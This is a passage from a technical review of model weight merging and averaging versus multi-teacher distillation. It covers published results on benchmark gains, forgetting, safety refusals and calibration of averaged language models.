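A more recent release used a much simpler merge. Accio's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes Occamy-1.0, an open model for long office tasks that involve files, code and software tools. Accio started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a finished model with 35 billion weights, and trained two specialists from it. It trained the Marathon specialist on long tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that favoured the shorter of two equally good attempts. It trained the Sprint specialist on a wider range of shorter tasks, with supervised fine-tuning only. Accio then took a plain average of the two specialists' weights and trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning.

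| Benchmark | Starting model | Average of the specialists | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (tasks across several applications) | 7.5 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| WildClawBench (open-ended agent tasks) | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Claw-Eval (tool use and work with a user) | 69.5 | 79.2 | 82.2 |

The averaged model beat both specialists on AutomationBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. On Claw-Eval it was slightly worse than the better specialist. On WildClawBench it scored 48.3, almost exactly halfway between the Marathon specialist's 50.8 and the Sprint specialist's 45.3. These results fit well with Accio's description of merging as a way to balance capabilities rather than a uniform improvement. Most of the gain over the starting model came from training the specialists.

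The last stage raised the Claw-Eval score by 3 points and lowered the AutomationBench score by 1.4, or about eight of its 600 tasks. That drop could be chance. Accio also tried SLERP, which did about as well on Claw-Eval but worse on a test of function calling.

### Checks on tensor layout and precision

Averaging two checkpoints is simple only if the same position in both files holds the same weight. Mixture-of-experts models such as Occamy come in more than one file format. One checkpoint may store each sub-network's weights separately, while another stacks them all in one large tensor. Each sub-network also has three weight matrices, two of which have the same shape. If the files list those two in a different order, a program can average the wrong pairs without an error message, and the merged model will be useless.

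Accio therefore first converted both specialists to a common layout. It then measured the cosine similarity between the matrices it was about to average. This value is close to 1 when the matrices point in nearly the same direction, as they should when both models were fine-tuned from one parent. A low or ambiguous value means the layout is wrong, and the program stops.

The second check concerns rounding. Large models usually store weights in 16-bit formats. The common bfloat16 format can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between, and its steps become coarser as numbers grow. If a program sums a weight across many models in this format, a running total of 4 plus 1.0078 becomes 5, which erases the small difference that fine-tuning made. Accio does the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers and converts back at the end. The extra precision hardly matters for an equal average of two bfloat16 models,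 because the program rounds only once either way. It matters more for a merge like Cohere's, with six models and unequal shares.

Some parts existed in only one specialist's file, such as an extra component that drafts future tokens to speed up text generation, and Accio copied these unchanged. It then recomputed a sample of the merged weights separately and required them to match the saved file exactly.

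### LongCat-Flash-Thinking and Kimi k1.5

Meituan merged its three LongCat specialists after large-scale reinforcement learning, which used nearly 20% as much compute as pre-training. For the merge, it cites DARE, which randomly drops part of each model's changes and enlarges the rest. A final round of general reinforcement learning then improved the model's robustness, safety and fit with human preferences. Meituan calls the fused model "nearly Pareto-optimal", meaning one could hardly improve any of its skills without making another worse.

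All three pipelines thus train the model again after merging. A likely reason, given in *Aryabhata 2*, is that merged models can behave inconsistently and often need more alignment training to behave coherently.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, merged models in its work on Kimi k1.5 (2025) to get good answers from fewer tokens. It averaged the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of one that answers briefly. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty produced a model that used tokens more efficiently than the merged one.

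### Whether elaborate methods help

These developers could plan their specialists, but Hitit and colleagues tested public fine-tuned models that nobody had trained to be merged. Only the simple addition of task vectors gave reliable gains. With this method, merges of two models beat the base model 49% of the time, merges of four did so 88% of the time, and merges of six or more always did. On average, only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their own base. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, only two of the 15 merges of two models beat the best individual fine-tuned model, and no larger merge did.

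With twelve models, two of the newer methods lowered the average score relative to the base, TSV-Merge by 2.4% and Iso-C by 5.4%. TSV-Merge finds the main directions of each model's weight changes and removes the overlap between models before combining them. Iso-C adds the changes together, then gives every main direction of the sum the same strength. Both methods moved the weights much further from the base than simple addition did, and Hitit and colleagues suspect that the merged models left the low-loss region.

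TIES did no harm but gained little. For each weight, it drops the smaller changes, finds the direction most of the remaining changes share, and averages only the changes in that direction. Hitit and colleagues then kept a tenth of the merged change, the setting that had worked best in their trials. A model so close to its base can't gain or lose much, so this is a weak test of TIES on compatible specialists.

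### How long specialists should train

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found that TIES can do much better, but only with specialists trained for longer than usual. They trained specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety from three small Qwen 3.5 models, the largest with 4 billion weights. Developers normally stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. The researchers saved checkpoints at lengths from a quarter of that to five times that, then merged the five specialists at each length.

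Plain averaging worked best with specialists trained for 25% to 75% of the usual training length. At five times the usual length, the merged models had lost 14 to 23 points on average. TIES scored highest at 1.5 to 3 times the usual length for the two smaller models and at 3 to 5 times for the largest. Its highest scores were 2.5 to 8.7 points above its scores at the usual length.

Kozodoi and colleagues argue that overtrained specialists learn more about their own domain but also pick up more noise. Plain averaging passes some of that noise into the merged model, whereas TIES first removes many of the small or contradictory weight changes. The loss barrier between specialists grew with training but remained moderate, so the specialists probably stayed in the same loss basin.

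The collapse in plain averaging's performance is too large to be due to chance. The gain for TIES is less certain, because the researchers compared the best of several training lengths with one fixed length, on the same benchmarks. They also never lowered the learning rate, and they trained small add-on matrices (adapters) instead of all the weights. Earlier work on CLIP and T5 found that overtraining hurt TIES as well. A developer who uses plain averaging should try stopping specialists early, but training them several times longer for TIES is much riskier.

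The choice of merging method also affected safety. On a set of harmful requests, plain averages of the 4-billion-weight specialists refused at most 25.5%. Adding scaled task vectors raised this to 50%, and TIES reached 68.5%. Plain averages likely refused less because only one of the five specialists had learned to refuse, and averaging keeps a fifth of what it learned.

### Distilling specialists into one model

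The main alternative to merging is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer still trains specialists, but uses them as teachers for one student model:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt from one domain.
2. The teacher for that domain reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for every next token along the way.
3. The optimizer moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

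Write $\pi$ for the student, $\pi_i$ for the teacher in domain $i$, $\alpha_i$ for that domain's share of the training, and $h_t$ for the prompt and the answer up to token $t$. The student minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

If the student gives two possible next tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.51. It falls to 0 when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives it one reward for a whole answer. Because the student writes the text, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

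Averaging mixes the specialists in the same proportions for every prompt, so giving the code specialist a larger share makes the merged model worse at something else. Distillation avoids this limit because the mathematics teacher supervises only mathematics and the code teacher only code, so the student can learn to behave differently on each. The teachers can also differ from the student in size or architecture, as long as they use the same tokenizer.

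This makes distillation far more work than a merge. The student must generate new answers throughout training, a teacher must process each one, and the developer needs suitable prompts for each domain. If a skill turns out too weak, changing the balance requires more training, whereas Cohere could try new shares in its merge. A version that takes less work fine-tunes the student on stored specialist answers that passed a correctness check. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a paper on multi-teacher distillation, this can recover most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student.

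### The limits of distillation

A distilled student can nearly match its teachers on familiar tasks and still lose ability on others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled them into fresh copies of the same model. Students with a single teacher reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B.

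The teachers' scores on those problems had fallen even further, by 11.4 points, so the students might have inherited the loss. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which is better than the student at the harder problems too. The student's score on them still ended 3 points below where it started.

The researchers counted a test as familiar if all three teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. On each unfamiliar test, then, at least one teacher had already got worse, so some loss was likely from the start. This makes the size of the first drop weaker evidence than the result with the larger teacher.

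Combining skills was harder still. One student learned from a coding teacher and a long-text teacher and improved at both skills, but its score on questions about long pieces of code, which require both, stayed at 44%. Its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Another student, taught coding and tool use, improved from 6.6% to 8.1% at repairing real software, but its teacher reached 9.8%.

Joint reinforcement learning was no better overall. On the harder mathematics problems, students with several teachers fell 11.2 points below the original model, and jointly trained models fell 15.7. Wang and colleagues did not tune either method's mixture of domains extensively. Their comparison also doesn't include a weight average of the teachers, so it can't show whether merging would have preserved more of the original model's ability.

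It does show that a distilled model is not equivalent to a merged one. In every case, the best-fitting combination of single-teacher students' weight changes explained less than a fifth of the squared size of the weight changes in a student with several teachers.

Better training data reduced the problem. When 10% of the prompts came from a broader collection of reasoning problems, the student of the larger model beat its starting point on all five mathematics tests. Including coding prompts on which the original model acted as the teacher raised the score on one competition test by 6.7 points and lowered the school mathematics score by only 0.2 points. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that NVIDIA does something similar for Nemotron 3 Ultra, where an earlier checkpoint of the student teaches the areas that no specialist covers. These remedies may matter for large models too, because Wang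 and colleagues found no reason in a preliminary run on a model with 235 billion weights to think that size alone solves the problem.

### From merging to distillation

Developers of large open models seem to be moving towards distillation. Wang and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and a DeepSeek model among the 2026 releases that combine specialists this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the same method with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. This evidence comes from the minority of developers who publish their methods. Some developers still merge, as Occamy-1.0 shows, but nobody has counted how many.

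A likely reason for the shift from merging to distillation is that specialists now go through much more reinforcement learning, which can push their weights in unrelated directions, making a merge less predictable. Distillation needs only the teachers' outputs. Developers with enough compute for long reinforcement-learning runs also have enough for a distillation run at the end.

Merging is still useful at the start of that run. *Branch and Consolidate* merges the specialists to initialise the student, so that its answers already resemble those of its teachers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) measured the benefit with specialists in science, questions about images, reading text in images, and robotics. After 50 updates, students that began as equal merges were 2.7 to 2.8 points ahead of one that began as the base model. They were only 0.3 points ahead of a student that began as the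 strongest specialist, but they reached the same performance in half as many updates. A merge takes almost no compute, so a developer who already has the specialists loses little by trying it first.

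## Testing the averaged model for robustness and lost behaviour

Averaging takes little compute, but it produces a new model that may behave differently from every model that went into it. Researchers often call averaged models more robust, but they use the word for four different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

| Property | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Score on data unlike the training data, such as sketches for a model fine-tuned on photographs |
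| Resistance to adversarial inputs | Share of attacks that succeed when someone searches for inputs that make the model fail |
| Retention of earlier skills | Score on the same benchmark before and after a training stage |
| Consistency of safety behaviour | Share of harmful requests the model refuses, and of harmless ones it answers |

### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its start

A model soup averages several fine-tuned models. Some months before the soup paper, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages a single fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from. WARP uses the same interpolation to move a policy back towards its starting point, as do most later attempts to recover lost skills or refusals.

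The problem they wanted to solve arises with models such as CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning by matching them to short captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ordinary photographs and worse at unusual images. With $\theta_0$ for the starting weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, WiSE-FT uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

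The table gives accuracy for their main CLIP model, using the same five shifted test sets as the later soup experiments.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets | Artworks and other renditions | Photographs chosen to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 76.6% | 73.4% | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 79.8% | 65.4% |
| Average, $\alpha$ = ½ | 86.8% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 79.9% |

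Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 on the shifted sets. The averaged model kept the whole ImageNet gain and also beat the starting model on the shifted sets. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted images too, so researchers have to check that a gain on the shifted sets isn't just a by-product of higher ImageNet accuracy. Higher ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the averaged model's advantage over the fine-tuned model, because the two are within a point of each other on ImageNet but the averaged model scores 8.3 points higher on the shifted sets.

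The result doesn't depend on finding the best $\alpha$. Choosing the best value for the shifted sets after seeing the scores raised their mean only from 76.9% to 77.4%. On six other kinds of shift, including satellite images from new regions and video frames, equal averaging beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on familiar data.

As in the later soup experiments, models with similar ImageNet scores could perform very differently on shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates that gave models 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets. Averaging each model with its starting weights made the choice of learning rate matter much less.

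Averaging works partly because each model tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better. Suppose the starting model scores a sketch of a lemon 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores it 3 and 4. The mean scores are 4.5 and 3, so the combined answer is "lemon", which is correct. If a developer fine-tunes only the final layer, averaging the weights gives exactly these mean scores, because the outputs are linear in that layer's weights. If the developer fine-tunes the whole network, averaging the weights only approximates the mean scores. The method also needs a starting model that can already do the task, since random guesses add no useful information.

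### Skills lost in preference training

Training a language model on human preferences can make it worse at things it could already do, a loss known as the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested averaging as a remedy in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on conversations, then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

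As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily. Scores on common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

The researchers then averaged the model from before preference training with the one from after it, in different proportions, and plotted each averaged model's benchmark score against its reward to get a trade-off curve. A higher curve means that the model keeps more of its old skill at the same reward. Averaging had a higher curve than nearly all the other methods, which included stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only small add-on matrices, and distilling from the old model. In a separate test with PPO, it also beat raising the KL penalty.

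Replay, which mixes pre-training text back into the new training, came closest to averaging. It kept more reading skill than averaging did, but less common sense and translation, even with four times as much old text as new. The old text came to 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pre-training data, so it may have included very little text relevant to some skills. Replay also requires extra training and the original data, which few outside developers have, whereas averaging lets a developer try a new point on the curve without more training.

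The trade-off between reward and benchmark scores differed across the network's layers. Averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers raised both, perhaps because all the tasks depend on the same basic features of words. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the early, middle and late layers separate shares in the average. They chose these shares to keep the reward high while holding the mean share fixed. They tried this on two public models with 7 billion or more weights, which other developers had trained by DPO.

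| Model | Wins against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Averaged with its start | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Averaged with its start | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight numbers improved, but the common-sense gains and the second model's 0.2-point gain in wins are small enough to be due to chance. Splitting the layers into six or nine groups instead of three slightly worsened the trade-off, probably because the extra shares overfitted the reward.

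### Tests on newer models

Lin and colleagues averaged two models that could already follow instructions. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) instead averaged finished chat models with the base models from pre-training. Their main experiments used SLERP, which on full weights should give nearly the same result as a plain average. These are their results for Gemma 3 12B.

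| Share of the chat model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) | Hard MATH problems | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

The equal average scored higher on MMLU-Pro than either parent. The same was true of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where the equal average scored 51.9, the base model 49.4 and the chat model 47.8. Nearby mixing ratios gave similar scores, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of ratio. But the equal average of the 12B model also lost almost 30 points on instruction following, which makes it a poor trade-off for a chatbot. Averaging with a base model partly undoes everything the model learned in post-training, including useful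 behaviour.

Mean scores can also hide forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to each question before and after post-training. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both times, but a tenth of the questions went from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right. The model has lost knowledge even though its score is the same. Some of the changes come from lucky guesses, so the researchers subtract an estimate of these. Here the estimate is 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3% of the questions, which leaves 7% as forgotten.

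Using this stricter count, Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. Lin and colleagues could still be right that averaging improves mean scores, because a model can gain more answers than it loses. A developer who cares about particular facts, such as the details of a programming library, should count the losses separately. Some "forgotten" answers may still be in the model but harder to draw out, which is one reason an average might recover them.

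### Resistance to attack

A model that classifies sketches accurately may still fail on inputs an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Wortsman and colleagues note that methods for resisting artificial changes to images, including attacks, usually don't help much with natural shifts.

The controlled evidence on soups comes mostly from image classifiers. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) studied several kinds of attack, including one that can change every pixel slightly and another that concentrates its changes on fewer pixels. The researchers trained a classifier to resist one kind of attack, fine-tuned it briefly against the others, and averaged the resulting models. Adjusting each model's share of the average changed the balance between the kinds of resistance. For the two most different kinds of attack, however, training one model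 against both from the start gave a better balance than any soup.

A shared training history also matters when averaging ordinary and robust models. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that averaging an ordinary classifier with an independently trained robust one fails. It proposes training the two together with most of their weights in common, then averaging only the small parts that differ.

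Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that, in language models, a merged model's refusals on a fixed list of harmful prompts did not predict how well it resisted adaptive attacks, and that the weakness often came from the base model rather than the merge. A developer therefore needs to test the base model in the same way to learn whether merging did any harm. None of these experiments averaged repeated runs of one post-training recipe, so they don't settle whether a model averaged from runs with different seeds is harder to attack than the individual models.

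### Refusals that averaging restored

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on patient-doctor conversations with three seeds, then averaged each fine-tuned model with the original chat model. They counted how many harmful requests from the AdvBench and HEx-PHI collections got a harmful answer.

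| Model | Medical score | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.52 | 0% | 1.22% |
| After medical fine-tuning | 0.57 | 30.06% | 38.85% |
| Averaged with the original | 0.57 | 0.32% | 4.06% |
| Three seeds merged with the original | 0.55 | 0.58% | 2.13% |

AdvBench has 520 requests, so harmful answers fell from about 156 to fewer than two, with no loss in the medical score. The effect was smaller where fine-tuning had done less damage. On HEx-PHI, the rate of harmful answers fell from 9.79% to 1.92% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.03% to 4.60% for Gemma-2B. SLERP and DARE restored much less safety than the plain average and left 24% and 23% harmful answers on HEx-PHI. SLERP should nearly match the plain average here, so differences in settings may partly explain its result.

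The row with three seeds is the closest available test of averaging runs from one recipe. It used a method called Model Stock and always included the original model. Farn and colleagues did not report a soup of the three seeds alone, so the experiment can't show whether any benefit came from the seeds' separate mistakes cancelling or entirely from including the original model. The original model seems the more likely source, because all three seeds trained on the same medical data and averaging doesn't remove a fault that every run shares.

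In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues mixed the weight changes from training in a specialist field with those from alignment training, which made the specialist model safer without making it less useful. *SafeMERGE* merges in layers from a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned layers have moved away from safe behaviour.

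### Refusals that averaging removed

The same arithmetic makes a model less safe if the added ingredient is unsafe. Ma and colleagues merged each of three open chat models with a public fine-tune that no longer refused harmful requests. Before merging, two of the chat models gave harmful answers to 20% and 17% of 400 fixed requests. Those rates rose to 61% and 54% as the unsafe ingredient's share grew. Results from four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, so the choice of ingredient mattered far more than the choice of method.

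A mathematics ingredient did not harm these two models in this way. Their rates fell slightly, though mostly because of how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The third chat model was less safe to begin with, at 48%, and both ingredients made it worse. Apparently, a harmless ingredient can damage refusals that are already weak.

Including a base model in the average is also unsafe, because it hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. When Hu and colleagues gave the base model only a 10% share of the average, Gemma 3 12B's score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell from 86.4 to 58.2. Instruction following fell by less than a point, so a developer who tested only that would have seen almost no change. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed at any share, which suggests that averaging changed the model's behaviour but not its knowledge.

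In Hu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, all nine averages scored slightly lower on ToxiGen than the base model, between 57.8 and 59.3 compared with 60.3. The difference is small, but it is a reason to test the average rather than accept their argument that it can't be less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download.

Choosing ingredients by accuracy carries a similar risk, because a greedy soup protects only the abilities that its validation set tests. Kozodoi and colleagues experimented with five specialist models, only one of which had learned to refuse harmful requests. Greedy selection produced merged models that refused at most 23% of such requests. They suggest that the procedure may have left out the safety specialist whenever including it lowered the accuracy score.

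Merging two safety-trained models can produce a model that lacks one of their abilities. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to classify how harmful a request was, and another to refuse adversarial requests. With each of four merging methods, the merged model still refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, but its accuracy at judging harm fell to at most 12.9%. The refusal training had changed the weights in every layer more than the classification training had. An equal average halves both changes, so their relative sizes stay the same. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed that the merged model had largely lost the ability to tell degrees of harm apart.

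### What decides the outcome

The good and bad cases used nearly identical procedures, and the clearest difference between them is where the safe behaviour came from. In Farn and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning had damaged a safe starting model, so averaging with the starting model reduced the damage. Hu and colleagues' model had become safe through fine-tuning, and averaging it with the starting model weakened that protection. Before averaging a model with an earlier checkpoint, a developer should therefore check whether that checkpoint was already safe.

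The share of a weight change that is removed doesn't by itself predict how much behaviour will change. Farn and colleagues got the best results when the medical model made up about 50% to 60% of the average. Roughly half of the damaging weight change remained, yet nearly all the harmful answers disappeared. For Gemma 3 12B, removing a tenth of the weight change from post-training removed about two thirds of the gain in the ToxiGen score. One likely reason is that refusal works like a threshold. If a model refuses whenever some internal signal exceeds 5, lowering the signal from 9 to 6 changes nothing, while lowering it from 6 to 4 turns a refusal into an answer. So a small change in the weights can have a large effect on prompts near the threshold.

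The theory of averaging does not guarantee that the averaged model will keep behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. A low loss barrier means that the averaged model predicts the test text well, and developers usually measure the barrier on ordinary text. If harmful requests are rare in that text, the model can lose most of its refusals with little effect on the loss.

### Testing the final weights

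Safety tests of the individual models don't show that their average is safe, so the developer has to repeat the tests on the averaged weights. If training continues after the merge, as it did for Command A, Occamy-1.0 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking, the developer has to run them again afterwards. Testing the individual models is still useful for leaving out a bad one and for tracing a failure to its source.

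Harmon and colleagues' way of counting would suit this purpose well. The developer can give the same prompts to the average and all its ingredients, then list every harmful request that all the ingredients refused but the average answered. This list would reveal new failures that the overall refusal rate hides, since two models with the same rate may fail on different requests. The tests should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfect. If the developer uses safety scores to choose the shares, the final check needs fresh prompts.

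These checks take little compute compared with training. Farn and colleagues' two collections contain 850 requests in total, which a model can answer quickly. Tests by skilled attackers take much more time, but Ma and colleagues' finding that fixed prompts don't predict resistance to attack is a strong argument for repeating those tests on the release instead of relying on results from an early candidate.

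Outsiders can judge a safety result only if they know which weights it describes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports results for the final snapshots by default. Accio reported benchmark scores for both its averaged model and the final Occamy-1.0, so readers can see what the last stage of training changed. However, the three benchmarks compared earlier measure skill at work tasks, not refusals. A developer that averages weights could report safety results for both the averaged and final models, along with those for the ingredients.

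## Testing the averaged model for calibration

A well-calibrated model answers correctly about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Averaging can raise accuracy without improving calibration, so a developer who wants users to rely on a model's confidence has to test calibration separately.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

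$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

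A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. This model got 125 of 200 answers right, so reporting 62.5% confidence for every answer would bring its ECE to zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

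### Token probabilities and stated confidence

On a multiple-choice question, the tester can measure confidence by the probability the model gives each option. For longer answers, the tester can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but the product shrinks with length. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of about 37%.

A model's output can also include a confidence level in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Chatbot users normally see only this written confidence, which may not match the token probabilities.

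Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a method that falls between the two. They ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Some papers call this verbalized confidence, although the number comes from token probabilities. The tests of averaged models described below all use probabilities, so they don't show whether averaging improves the calibration of confidence that a model states in words.

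### Why ensembles improve calibration and soups may not

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, always with 90% confidence. When all three choose "yes", the ensemble's mean probability for "yes" is also 90%. When one chooses "no", the mean falls to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 63%. Models disagree more often on questions they get wrong, so the ensemble is less confident on the questions where it is more likely to be wrong.

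Ensembling works only if the models disagree. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) note in *Asymmetric Duos* that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights tend to settle in one loss basin, which limits the benefit of an ensemble. Such models also average well. Even so, in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023), ensembles of language models with separately trained adapters consistently improved both accuracy and ECE.

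An averaged model approximates an ensemble only when the weights are close together, and any difference between the two matters more for confidence than for accuracy. Accuracy depends on which answer scores highest, while confidence also depends on the size of its lead. In the earlier toy model, each copy tripled its input but the averaged model quadrupled it. Suppose the input is 0.5 and the output is one answer's lead over another. Each copy gives a lead of 1.5, or 82% confidence, and the averaged model gives a lead of 2, or 88%. They all choose the same answer, but the averaged model is more confident. With other weights, it could be less confident.

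In the soup paper, Wortsman and colleagues directly compared the calibration of a uniform soup and an ensemble. They fine-tuned 20 CLIP models that differed only in random seed, because other settings can also affect calibration, and measured calibration using bins that held equal numbers of answers. Both methods improved accuracy, but only the ensemble improved calibration, so a gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures, and they cover only one image model, so they don't settle what happens with language models.

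Some methods recover the ensemble's advantage by running several models. *ReForge* (2026) draws ten slightly different merged models and averages their predictions. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and ECE than adding random noise to the single merged model. But the developer then has to run ten models for each answer instead of one.

### How post-training makes models overconfident

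Pre-training rewards calibrated probabilities. Suppose the right answer to some kind of question is A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Its expected loss is 0.61 if it gives A a probability of 70%, but 1.39 if it gives A 99%. Xie and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, so it also favours calibration if the training data are representative.

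Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers encourages overconfidence. If answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right the other 30%, a model that chooses them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always choosing A gets 0.70, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%. A KL penalty slows this but doesn't reverse it. DPO has a similar effect because its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever their actual probabilities.

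Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how calibration changed while they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with automatically checked rewards. The model's mean confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so they also used a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that measure, the model was already badly overconfident before the training, at 0.312, and became somewhat more so, at 0.362.

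Xie and colleagues gave more supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Its mean ECE across seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, while further training with DPO or GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, made its confidence less reliable. The supervised data covered the same seven tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

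### Between the base model and the chat model

If post-training damages calibration, mixing some of the base model back in might repair it. Hu and colleagues tested this on four sizes of Gemma 3, three of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B, using the interpolation described earlier. They measured ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Big-Bench Hard. On MMLU-Pro, ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and from 0.19 to 0.66 for the chat models.

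The table shows Gemma 3 12B. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Share of the chat model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% / 0.024 | 34.7% / 0.046 | 54.3% / 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% / 0.173 | 35.3% / 0.175 | 60.1% / 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% / 0.265 | 35.2% / 0.272 | 61.7% / 0.146 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% / 0.352 | 34.9% / 0.368 | 62.6% / 0.202 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% / 0.430 | 33.1% / 0.471 | 62.5% / 0.260 |
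| 1 (chat model) | 39.8% / 0.533 | 33.6% / 0.597 | 63.3% / 0.325 |

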